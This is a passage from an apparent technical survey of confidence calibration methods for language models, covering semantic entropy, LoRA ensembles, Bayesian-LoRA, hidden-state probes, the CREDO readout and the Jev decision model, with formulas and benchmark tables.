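The only language-model example repeats the oil question 15 times. Three answers appear once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 3/15, or 0.200, and the correction raises it to 0.204. This is closer to the "true" value of 0.210, but any small step towards one half would have been too, and Vipulanandan and colleagues assumed the 0.210 instead of measuring it.

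Together, the two papers offer a minor variation on Good-Turing and a plausible way to rank answers from small open models. Neither tests whether the resulting confidences are calibrated.

### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Sampling can miss a false belief because the model may repeat it every time. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten runs, its semantic entropy and kernel language entropy are 0, its sampled confidence is 1, and the Good-Turing estimate of unseen answers is 0. MIT News makes the same objection to repeated prompting, which measures how confident a model is in itself, even when it is wrong.

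Semantic calibration limits how often a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every run. If a calibrated model answers this consistently on each of 100 questions, nearly all of those answers are right. Calibration doesn't identify the few wrong ones, however, and many post-trained models aren't semantically calibrated.

One reply is to claim only that semantic entropy detects confabulations, which are false answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. Researchers who use the method often present it this way. Vipulanandan and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors that a model has learned from widespread misconceptions. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but a user who wants to know whether an answer is true still has to worry about both kinds of error.

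Another approach varies the question as well as the random draw, in the hope that the model will not repeat a false belief when the wording changes. Seifi and colleagues tested a method that gradually alters both the image and the text of the question. Its average AUROC was 0.71, the same as for semantic entropy with the same number of samples. If the model has seen a misconception many times in training, it may well repeat it however the question is worded.

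Researchers at MIT instead compare models from different developers, which may not make the same errors. Digital Watch's *MIT develops method to detect overconfident AI* reports that their measure, TU, outperformed individual uncertainty measures on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and mathematics. If one model always answers "Sydney" and the others answer "Canberra", the disagreement reveals the problem that repeated sampling missed. The comparison fails when all the models have learned the same misconception, as models trained on much of the same public text might. Catching a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a trusted reference or a set of checked answers.

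## Keeping several versions of the weights

Drawing several answers from one set of weights shows how much a model's replies vary, but not whether slightly different weights that fit the training data about equally well would give the same answer. If they wouldn't, the data didn't determine the answer. Researchers mostly apply this idea to fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an already trained model to a particular task. Small datasets often make fine-tuned models overconfident, and low-rank adapters let researchers keep several versions using little extra memory.

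### Why a few hundred examples make a model too sure

*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) shows the problem in LLaMA-13b. Before fine-tuning, with three example answers in the prompt, the model was well calibrated but often wrong on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Fine-tuning made it more accurate but also very confident in its remaining wrong answers.

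This happens because cross-entropy loss favours probabilities that match the model's accuracy, but only on the training questions. An adapter with six million weights, the size Wang and colleagues used, can memorise the answers to 400 questions. Its accuracy on those questions is then 100%, so training keeps pushing its confidence towards 1. Raising confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 on every training answer, for example, lowers the loss by 0.095 nats. The model carries this confidence over to new questions, where it is right much less often.

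Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Bayesian-LoRA*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on the small version of WinoGrande, where the model chooses which of two words fits a blank in a sentence. It answered 68% of the test questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.308. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 99%.

### A distribution over adapters

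An ordinary low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix $W_{\text{pre}}$ of the original model fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_{\text{pre}}+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but at rank 9, $A$ and $B$ together have only 73,728. Training finds one setting of these weights and discards all information about how well other settings would have done.

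A Bayesian method keeps that information as a probability distribution. It starts from a prior, which says how plausible each setting $\theta$ is before training. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, centre the prior on the original weights, so a large change needs strong support from the data. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the training answers $D$, and rescaling, produces the posterior $p(\theta\mid D)$. To answer a question $x$, one averages the predictions over the posterior, in practice with $N$ random draws:

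$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y\mid x,\theta_n)$$

This method averages the adapters' probabilities, so each sampled adapter needs its own run of the model. On a question with two options, if one adapter gives A a probability of 0.9 and another gives B 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each. If both give A 0.9, the average stays at 0.9. Averaging lowers confidence where the adapters disagree and leaves it unchanged where they agree. Temperature scaling can't do this because it applies the same correction to every question. In principle, averaging can improve discrimination as well as calibration.

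The exact posterior over millions of weights is out of reach, so Lin and colleagues approximate it. For each of the matrices $A$ and $B$ in each adapted layer they introduce a much smaller matrix $U$, of 9 by 9 in their main tests, and put the uncertainty mainly there. One draw works as follows:

1. The program draws 81 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution whose centre and width it has learned.
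2. A small invertible network, called a normalising flow, bends that distribution into a more flexible shape and outputs $U$.
3. Two learned matrices, $T_r$ and $T_c$, expand $U$ to the full size of $A$ or $B$, as $T_rUT_c$, and the program adds a little random noise with scale $\lambda$.
4. The program multiplies $B$ by $A$, adds the result to the original weights and runs the model.

Training maximises a quantity known as the evidence lower bound:

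$$\mathbb E\bigl[\log p(D\mid W)\bigr]-\text{KL}\bigl(q(U)\,\|\,p(U)\bigr)-\frac d2\bigl(\lambda^2-1-2\ln\lambda\bigr)$$

The first term rewards draws that predict the training answers well. The second penalises the learned distribution $q(U)$ for moving away from the prior $p(U)$, and the third, where $d$ is the number of adapter weights, grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Fitting the data alone would favour collapse to a single setting of the weights, and both penalties counteract this. The spread that remains depends partly on design choices, because Lin and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at 0.03 and the width of the distribution over $U$ at 0.1.

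They also checked that the spread matters. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, they trained a version with almost no spread and no flow. Its accuracy was 77.8% and its ECE 0.098, practically the same as for an ordinary adapter. Restoring the spread lowered ECE to 0.058 and raised accuracy to 79.0%. Adding the flow raised accuracy to 81.6% but hardly changed ECE.

### Separating disagreement from shared doubt

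Several sets of predictions allow a more detailed diagnosis than a single confidence. Balabanov and Linander use a formula that splits the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n)}_{\text{average entropy}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{KL}(p_n\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

Disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, is zero when all the adapters make the same prediction and positive otherwise.

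Suppose two adapters give the same answer to a yes-or-no question with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, and the total entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln0.7+0.3\ln0.3)=0.611\text{ nats}$$

The adapters' entropies are 0.325 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.509. The remaining 0.102 nats of the total entropy come from disagreement between the adapters. If both had given 0.7, the mean probability and total entropy would be unchanged, but the disagreement would be zero.

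Researchers usually interpret disagreement as missing knowledge and average entropy as ambiguity in the question. Balabanov and Linander illustrate ambiguity with "The color of the sky is", which has several good continuations. But they also expect a language model asked for the square root of 123456789 to have high average entropy, even though the question has exactly one answer, because the model's architecture may be unable to do the calculation.

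The same difficulty affects the earlier examples of the prime number and the obscure painter. If every adapter spreads its probability evenly over the same eight primes, the average entropy is $\ln 8$, or 2.08 nats, and disagreement is zero. The painter question gets the same two values if every adapter spreads its probability evenly over the same eight birth years, so the split identifies it as missing knowledge only if the adapters favour different years. High disagreement is good evidence that the model lacks knowledge, but low disagreement doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

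### Other ways to get several versions

The simplest alternative is an ensemble, in which developers train several adapters separately and average their predictions. The adapters differ because each starts from different random values and goes through the training data in a different order. Wang and colleagues found that either source of variation was enough on its own, with data order contributing more. A copy of LLaMA-13b takes 25 GB of disk space and an adapter takes 30 MB, so five adapters add only 150 MB to one copy of the model. Their ensembles usually improved both accuracy and calibration. On CommonsenseQA, with 8,741 training questions, a five-adapter ensemble was right 83% of the time with an ECE of 0.06. On the science and engineering part of MMLU, with only 411 training questions, its accuracy was 41% and its ECE was still 0.40, because the adapters had all become overconfident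 in similar ways. Strong weight decay, which pulls the adapter's weights towards zero during training, removed much of this overconfidence but often lowered accuracy somewhat.

Averaging can also make calibration worse. In *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues tested 16-member ensembles, mainly on images. On CIFAR-100, a single adapted network had an ECE of 0.014 and the ensemble had 0.035. The ensemble was more accurate but underconfident, because averaging had raised its accuracy more than its confidence. But on photographs of skin lesions, the ensemble reduced the ECE from the single network's 0.085 to 0.037.

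Dropout at run time needs only one trained adapter. During training, dropout discourages memorisation by setting a share of the network's internal values, randomly chosen at each step, to zero. Developers normally switch it off after training. If they leave it on, each run uses a slightly different network, and they can average the results. The method is easy to add, but the developer chooses the share of values to drop, and that share doesn't change with the evidence for an answer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, dropout was only marginally better than a single adapter and much worse than an ensemble of the same size.

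A Laplace approximation builds the distribution after training. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values $\theta^*$, and uses the result as the width of a bell-shaped distribution:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\theta^*,H^{-1})$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A single weight with second derivative 100 has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the second derivative is 1, the standard deviation rises to 1, because the data constrain the weight less. For an adapter with 4.48 million weights, the full matrix would have about 20 trillion entries, so researchers use compact approximations or apply the method only to the last layer.

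Epistemic networks, or epinets, use a small extra network to vary the large model's predictions. The small network takes the large model's internal features and a random vector $z$, and adds a correction that depends on $z$ to the large model's prediction. Part of the small network stays fixed at random values, and training adjusts the rest. The trained part can learn to cancel the random part where there is plenty of data, so predictions for different values of $z$ agree there but continue to differ where data are scarce. The large model runs once per question, and only the small network runs again for each $z$.

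*On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) compared dropout, Laplace approximations and epinets on deciding whether to publish comments. The program received a reward of 1 for publishing a harmless comment, −0.5 for publishing a toxic one and 0.5 for withholding either. A program that withholds a comment never learns whether it was harmless, so one that ignores its own uncertainty can keep withholding comments it should publish. Last-layer Laplace did best on all four datasets, with the epinet slightly behind. The models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The study measured lost reward, so its results don't show whether the confidences were calibrated.

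### How Bayesian-LoRA compares

Lin and colleagues compared their method with most of these alternatives, using Llama-2-7B on six question sets: two sizes of WinoGrande, easy and hard school science questions from ARC, OpenBookQA, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table averages the results over all six. BLoB is an earlier Bayesian adapter that treats its weights as independent. Times are relative to an ordinary adapter's.

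| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log score (lower is better) | Training time | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 75.9% | 0.180 | 1.42 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout at run time | 75.6% | 0.173 | 1.31 | 4 | 4 |
| Temperature scaling | 75.7% | 0.064 | 0.60 | not given | not given |
| Laplace, whole adapter | 76.1% | 0.048 | 0.57 | 1.12 | 4.36 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 77.6% | 0.051 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 6.3 (with 4 draws) |
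| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 draws | 78.0% | 0.050 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 2.79 |

The 84% cut in ECE that Lin and colleagues emphasise is Bayesian-LoRA's largest, measured against an uncorrected adapter on the smallest dataset, where ECE fell from 0.308 to 0.049. On average, it is no better calibrated than the stronger alternatives, and even temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement in ECE. Bayesian-LoRA's clearer advantages are slightly higher accuracy and faster answers than the other Bayesian methods. It needs only 1.003 times the peak training memory of an ordinary adapter.

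Its log score on the small WinoGrande set was 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 that a constant 50% would get on a two-option question. A few wrong answers given with near certainty would explain this despite an ECE of 0.049, because they worsen the log score a lot but barely change ECE. Lin and colleagues didn't report AUROC, so the possible gain in discrimination is untested there.

The evidence for Bayesian-LoRA is stronger on unfamiliar questions. When adapters were trained on OpenBookQA and tested on MMLU subjects, its ECE on law was 0.165, against 0.239 for the Laplace method and 0.352 for an ordinary adapter. It also had a lower ECE than Laplace on computer science and health, but on engineering its ECE was higher, at 0.204 against 0.128. These calibration errors are still large. The model answered only 38% of the law questions correctly, so a reader who trusted its confidence would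 accept many wrong answers.

Newer models have less calibration error to correct. On the hard ARC questions, an ordinary adapter had an ECE of 0.261 with Llama-2-7B but only 0.043 with Qwen3-14B, which Bayesian-LoRA reduced to 0.033. Higher accuracy explains some of the difference between the models, because a model that is right 91% of the time can't have an ECE above 0.09 through overconfidence alone.

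The largest model Lin and colleagues tested was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. On competition-style problems from the MATH dataset, ECE fell from 0.090 to 0.063 and accuracy barely changed. This ECE was measured on the model's predictions over the text of worked solutions, so it doesn't show that final answers given at 70% are right 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues used models with 13 billion parameters, and Balabanov and Linander used models with 7 billion. None of these studies shows how well the approach works on the largest current models.

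### What extra adapters can't fix

Most of the evidence comes from questions with a fixed list of options, where averaging probabilities is easy. In long free text, one can average the adapters' probabilities for each token, but this still measures confidence in the wording rather than in the claim. Lin and colleagues averaged token probabilities this way on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and reduced the log score from 1.75 to 1.66. To measure confidence in a claim, one could have each adapter write a reply and use a program to group the replies by meaning, but this would require the computation of both methods.

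All the adapters also share the original model's weights, so a misconception from pre-training can persist in every adapter, just as it can in every repeated answer. Disagreement between the adapters then stays near zero. Comparing adapters therefore reveals uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, but much less about what it learned in pre-training.

Averaging doesn't guarantee consistency either. If the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to more than 1 under every adapter, their averages do too. Lin and colleagues kept the wording of their prompts fixed, so their results don't show whether confidence stays the same when a prompt is reworded.

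The model's stated confidence need not match the averaged probability, so readers benefit only if the program displays the calculated probability or further training teaches the model to state it. Developers can merge the average adapter into the original weights to make answers as fast as with ordinary LoRA, but this leaves only one version of the model, so there is no disagreement to measure.

### Warming up on random noise

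*Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence*) describes a method from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) that addresses overconfidence by training a network on random noise before any real data. Their earlier preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), traces overconfidence partly to the random values a network starts with, which can make it highly confident before it has learned anything. Noise contains nothing to learn, so the warm-up lowers confidence to the level of chance, which is 0.1 with ten possible answers. The Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* reports that networks trained this way were better at lowering their confidence on data they hadn't learned.

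KAIST's *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* lists generative AI among the expected uses, which is a forecast rather than a result from testing a language model. The method also wouldn't directly address overconfidence from adapter training. Developers usually set the matrix $B$ to zero at the start, so the adapted model begins with exactly the same behaviour as the pre-trained one. Its overconfidence develops later, as it memorises the fine-tuning data.

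## Adding a confidence output to the model

Sampling ten answers, or running several adapters, multiplies the cost of every question. A small added component can instead read a confidence from the calculation the model does anyway. At each token, every layer of the network computes a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the next layer takes as its input. If these numbers tend to differ between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, the component can learn the difference and turn the hidden state $h$ into a probability in one pass. In its simplest form it takes a weighted sum and squeezes the result between 0 and 1:

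$$c=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Developers fit $w$ and $b$ on example questions. The methods differ mostly in how much of the rest of the model they train at the same time.

### Probes on a frozen model

If the model's own weights stay fixed, researchers call the added component a probe. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several probes on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, so it gives an estimate before the model starts its answer.

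The most direct method is to train the probe to predict correctness, using a few thousand of the model's answers that developers have marked right or wrong. A semantic entropy probe has the same form, but it learns to predict whether the semantic entropy of repeated answers is high or low, so it needs no answer key.

Semantic Self-Distillation, which Phillips and colleagues propose, also does without an answer key. It predicts the whole spread of answers instead of a single number:

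1. The model answers each of 4,000 training questions 32 times at a temperature of 1.
2. A separate embedding model turns every reply into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. A standard compression step shortens each list to 16 numbers, $z$.
3. A small network with 0.6 to 10 million weights reads $h$ and outputs a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over $z$. Training raises the density that the mixture gives to the model's actual replies:

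$$q(z\mid h)=\sum_k \pi_k(h)\,\mathcal N\bigl(z;\mu_k(h),\sigma_k^2(h)\bigr)$$

4. For a new question, the uncertainty is the Rényi entropy of the mixture, $-\ln\int q(z\mid h)^2dz$. This has an exact formula, so it needs no sampling.

The training set requires 128,000 replies, which the developer generates only once. A semantic entropy probe needs the same replies plus about a thousand entailment checks between them per question, or four million in all. Self-distillation replaces the checks with one embedding per reply.

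The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors on TriviaQA and on MMLU questions that make sense without their answer options.

| Method | Work per new question | Training target | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 replies and entailment checks | none | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Correctness probe | one pass | graded answers | 0.771 | 0.679 |
| Semantic entropy probe | one pass | high or low semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.628 |
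| Spread of embedded replies | 32 replies | none | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic Self-Distillation | one pass | embedded replies | 0.708 | 0.623 |

The correctness probe was the best of the low-compute methods on both datasets, and it beat semantic entropy on MMLU. A developer who has graded answers should probably start with it. Self-distillation scored 0.05 below the semantic entropy probe on TriviaQA and about the same on MMLU, so the reasons to use it are that it takes less compute to train and that the mixture has other uses. For example, the mixture's density detected answers that belonged to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95 for most models, though it barely separated right from wrong answers to the question asked (0.52 to 0.62).

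On TriviaQA, self-distillation slightly outscored the 32-reply measure it imitates. Phillips and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the small network generalises from similar questions, so it can assign some uncertainty even when all 32 replies repeat the same mistake. The network would presumably miss errors on a topic where the model's answers hardly ever vary.

Semantic entropy may also be a poor target for some tasks. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, fitted such probes to three programming models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, grouping programs by what they do. The correlation between the probe's uncertainty and whether the code passed its tests was only −0.20 to −0.48. Rewriting code whenever the probe's uncertainty was high lowered the share of solved problems on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, by 3.2 to 9.7 percentage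 points. These losses are all multiples of 3.23 points, or one problem in 31, so they probably amount to one to three problems and could be chance. Rewriting code until it passed its tests raised the share by up to 26 points.

These studies measured discrimination or correlation, so they don't show that the probability a correctness probe outputs is calibrated. The entropy from self-distillation isn't a probability.

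### Training the features as well

A frozen probe can use only the distinctions that the hidden state already contains, and only if a weighted sum can pick them out. In 2024, researchers who worked with open models argued that this limits the estimate too much. They graded a small set of answers and trained a low-rank adapter together with the confidence output. For one answer with outcome $y$, the cross-entropy loss $\ell$ has two relevant derivatives:

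$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}=(c-y)\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=(c-y)\,w$$

When the model is frozen, training changes only the probe. With an adapter, training also propagates the error back through the layers that produce the probe's input $h$, so those layers can learn to make evidence about correctness easier to detect. The developer can switch the adapter off while the model writes its answer, which leaves accuracy unchanged, and switch it on for a second pass that judges the answer.

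Training on a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the baseline methods of the time. Good performance required training the features, and asking for a confidence in the prompt was not enough to get calibrated numbers. The estimators also worked on answers from other models, so one estimator can serve several models. This suggests that much of what an estimator learns is how hard a question looks or how plausible an answer sounds, neither of which depends on which model wrote the answer.

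### A readout that the scoring rule can train

Researchers have since applied the same idea to reasoning models. Correctness-only reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the model has no incentive to lower its confidence in a wrong answer. The usual remedy is to have the model write its confidence as a number after its answer, and to base part of the reward on how well that number matches the outcome. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that having the model write the number hinders training.

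Suppose a model writes "0.9" and its answer is wrong. The program sampled that number from the model's token probabilities. A small change in the weights either leaves the sampled number at 0.9 or makes it jump to another value, so training can't pass a gradient from the Brier score back through the sampling step. It can only use the score as a reward and make "0.9" less likely in that context. This update doesn't indicate whether 0.7 or 0.2 would have been better. Training can compare those numbers only after the model has written them in other runs.

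The method of Fan and colleagues, called CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and never draws between them. After the answer, the program reads their logits and computes

$$c=\sigma(z_H-z_L)$$

With a squared loss and a target $t$, the slope with respect to the model's weights $\theta$ is

$$\frac{\partial (c-t)^2}{\partial\theta}=2(c-t)\,c(1-c)\,\frac{\partial (z_H-z_L)}{\partial\theta}$$

If $c$ is 0.9 and the target is 0, the factor in front is 2 × 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.162. This single answer is therefore enough to calculate which way to move each weight and how far. At $c=0.99$ the factor is only about 0.02, so the squared loss is slow to correct the most extreme mistakes. The logarithmic score doesn't have this problem, because its factor is $c-t$.

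Drawing the number also adds noise to the score. If the written confidence $\hat q$ has mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat q-t)^2\bigr]=(\bar q-t)^2+v$$

If a model is right 80% of the time, always writing 0.8 gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, while writing 0.6 and 1.0 equally often gives a worse score of 0.20. A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number in the same situation. In the tests, however, written confidences clustered on a few values, equivalent to fewer than ten equally common ones, and many right and wrong answers were given the same number.

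CREDO's target isn't purely the outcome of one answer. The model answers each training question eight times, and the target mixes the outcome $a$ with the average accuracy $\bar a$ of the eight attempts:

$$t=\gamma a+(1-\gamma)\bar a$$

If six of the eight attempts are right and $\gamma=0.5$, a right answer has a target of 0.875 and a wrong one a target of 0.375. This makes the target less noisy but pulls the confidence towards the average for the question. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that even the best possible readout is then a biased estimate of the chance that an individual answer is right. Of the values of $\gamma$ they tried, 0.5 gave the best Brier scores.

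One study trained Qwen3-8B in several ways and compared the results on seven sets of mathematics problems. RLCR includes a Brier score in the reward, while DCPO rewards the answer and the written confidence separately.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident 80% | ECE on mathematics after training on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, written number | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 91.5% | 0.335 |
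| RLCR, written number | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 91.0% | 0.170 |
| DCPO, written number | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 94.1% | 0.205 |
| CREDO, readout | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 96.2% | 0.117 |

CREDO's accuracy, ECE and AUROC in the table come from one training run, whereas the other figures are averages of three. CREDO's advantage on mathematics is large enough that this probably doesn't matter. Its advantage was smaller on programming problems, where RLCR matched its ECE. Among the 80% of programming answers each method was most confident in, DCPO got 67.9% right and CREDO 68.6%, a difference within the noise.

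For the three models that write their confidence as a number, Fan and colleagues also tried averaging over the probabilities of the possible digits instead of sampling one. On mathematics, this raised the AUROC of the correctness-only model from 0.775 to 0.864 but lowered its ECE only from 0.199 to 0.192. For RLCR, AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.852 and ECE stayed at about 0.16. Averaging helps identify which answers are doubtful, but the level of confidence still depends on training.

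CREDO's higher accuracy has causes other than the readout. The model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before the readout, and training gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence. Removing the written analysis lowered accuracy on mathematics to 70.9% but left ECE almost unchanged at 0.096. Removing the extra weighting also lowered accuracy. The results therefore support using the readout to improve calibration, but they don't show that the readout alone makes a model better at mathematics.

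### Narrow Decision Models

Decision models drop text generation altogether. A program sends a document and a question with a fixed list of answers, and the model returns a probability for each answer. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe one for a single organisation's decisions, such as which office should handle a court letter. It uses an encoder, a network that reads a text in both directions and doesn't write. About 110 million of the encoder's weights take part in training, and the new components add 6.4 million. A request goes through four steps:

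1. The program splits the request into blocks: the document, each question about it and each possible answer. Every block starts with a special marker token.
2. The encoder processes all the blocks together, but a mask restricts what each one can draw on. The document block uses only itself, a question also uses the document, and an answer option uses its own text, its question and the document. Options never use each other's text, and they all have the same position number.
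3. A small network compares the hidden states at the options' markers without using their order.
4. A softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A yes-or-no question gets a single probability through $\sigma$ instead. The list can include "none of these", which lets the model abstain.

Since position numbers don't distinguish the options, the order of the options can't affect the result beyond rounding error. Antunes and colleagues confirmed this on 905 questions, where shuffling the options never changed the chosen answer. A small ordinary language model that scored the same options changed its answer on 41% of the questions.

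Their argument about training concerns what to do when the right answer is known. One open imitation of the commercial model Jev uses reinforcement learning. It draws an option $a$ according to the model's probabilities $p$ and pays $c_a-p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average update is

$$\sum_a p_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla\ln p_a=\sum_a(c_a-p_a)\nabla p_a=-\tfrac12\nabla\sum_a(p_a-c_a)^2$$

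The sampling method's average update is half the update from minimising the Brier score directly, so sampling adds only noise. Suppose there are two options, the model gives the right one a probability of 0.8, and $z$ is the right option's logit minus the wrong one's. The direct method raises $z$ by 0.128 (in units of the learning rate) every time. The sampling method raises it by 0.04 in 80% of draws and by 0.16 in the other 20%, which averages 0.064. Doubling the sampling method's learning rate would make the averages equal, but the noise would remain.

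Reinforcement learning makes sense when the developer sees only the result of the chosen action. For example, when an office returns a misrouted letter, the developer doesn't learn which office should have received it. The reward also has to encourage calibrated probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, a model routing letters that belong to office A 70% of the time does best by giving A a probability of 1 instead of 0.7.

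Antunes and colleagues train with the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and the Brier score, which limits the effect of mislabelled examples. The trained model was still overconfident when choosing from a list on new synthetic letters: its average confidence was 0.865 and its accuracy 0.678. As with the fine-tuned adapters, training with a proper scoring rule didn't guarantee calibration on new questions. Temperature scaling then cut the ECE on these questions from 0.188 to 0.033, but raised it from 0.012 to 0.030 on yes-or-no questions.

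### What outsiders know about Jev

TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first widely discussed decision model, in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), credits the model to a new architecture, a parallel sampler and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has published the interface, the price and a list of known weaknesses. According to Antunes and colleagues, it has not published the architecture or the training method, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the open imitation's reward resembles Jev's. The training data aren't public either. Almeida also writes that Jev can't hallucinate. It can't return an answer outside the list of possible answers, but it can assign a high probability to a wrong answer on that list.

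Outsiders can still test the probabilities. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 1.13 that used some 346,000 requests from 37 datasets and cost less than $10. Jev's probabilities were well calibrated when it chose from a list. Its yes-or-no probabilities ranked cases well but were often too high or too low. On a set of prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, its AUROC, a measure of ranking, was 0.982, yet it caught only half of the attacks at a cut-off of 0.5. Tuning the cut-off on labelled examples raised its score for finding unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

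*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern on questions whose true probabilities are known. The yes-or-no probabilities were close to the truth, with an average overlap of 0.918 out of 1, and the probabilities for lists were worse. Jev tended to give an option a very high probability once its true probability reached 0.5. Both results can hold because most benchmark questions have one right answer. A model that usually finds that answer can report high probabilities and be calibrated, but the same habit produces overconfidence on a question about a loaded die.

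Jev's calibration also varies by subject. In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), its ECE on examination questions was 0.063, but its AUROC on complex diagnostic cases was only 0.645. When the correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer", Jev chose it 10.5% of the time. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the answer options turned many more right answers into wrong ones than repeating the question with the options in the same order, though overall accuracy stayed about the same.

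OpenAI now sells a similar service. *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, by the email security company Abnormal, compares both with 34 open decision models on 1,985 synthetic emails. It measures how many attacks each model could catch if 99% of its alarms had to be genuine. Most of the models, including all the open ones Abnormal hosted itself, caught only a small fraction of the attacks, while OpenAI's service caught many more.

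### New labels, new tasks and retrained models

A confidence output learns to predict the labels in its training data, including their errors. In a first trial on real legal documents, Antunes and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.011 across 28 types of document. The labels came from a language model that the company already used for the job, so the ECE measures how well confidence predicts agreement with that model. If its labels are wrong 10% of the time and the new model copies the errors, a confidence of 0.95 would correspond to an accuracy of about 0.86. Phillips and colleagues also used a single language model to grade the answers in their tests, and they say its bias can't be ruled out.

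Confidence estimates usually become somewhat less accurate on a new task. When Phillips and colleagues trained self-distillation on TriviaQA and tested it on MMLU, or the reverse, average AUROC dropped by 0.04 to 0.05. That would leave it at roughly 0.66 on TriviaQA and 0.58 on MMLU, not far above chance. CREDO held up better, with an ECE of 0.117 on mathematics after training only on code, but both fields have answers that a program can check. The narrow decision model's temperature, fitted on synthetic letters, worsened its estimates on everyday requests to a voice assistant, raising the logarithmic score from 0.123 to 0.232.

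It is hard to tell which tasks are new to Jev. Deußer and colleagues found that it answered MMLU's calculation-heavy questions more accurately than the rest, unlike the two open models they tested. They ruled out shallow memorisation, but not the possibility that Jev had memorised pairs of questions and answers. If Jev saw such pairs in training, its good calibration on them is weak evidence that it is well calibrated on questions it hasn't seen.

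Retraining the main model may also make an existing probe unreliable, although none of the experiments described here tested this. A probe's weights refer to particular directions in the hidden state, and further training can change what those directions represent. Retraining can also change the model's error rate. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% on some group of questions while their hidden states stay much the same, a probe that was calibrated before will be about 15 points underconfident on those questions.

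An estimator that runs on a saved copy of the old model avoids the first problem, because the copy's hidden states don't change. The 2024 finding that estimators work on other models' answers suggests it would still rank the new answers reasonably well. The developer would have to check its overall confidence level against newly graded answers and keep a second model running. A readout like CREDO's is trained while the model learns to answer, so it stays current as long as its loss remains part of training. A later training stage that rewards only correctness could undo the calibration.

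Customers of a hosted service don't control when the model changes. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) already tests Jev 1.14, which had an average ECE of 0.045 across most of its perception, reading and reasoning tasks. A customer who tuned a cut-off on version 1.13 would need to recheck it on labelled examples before relying on it with 1.14.

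## Supervised training of stated confidence

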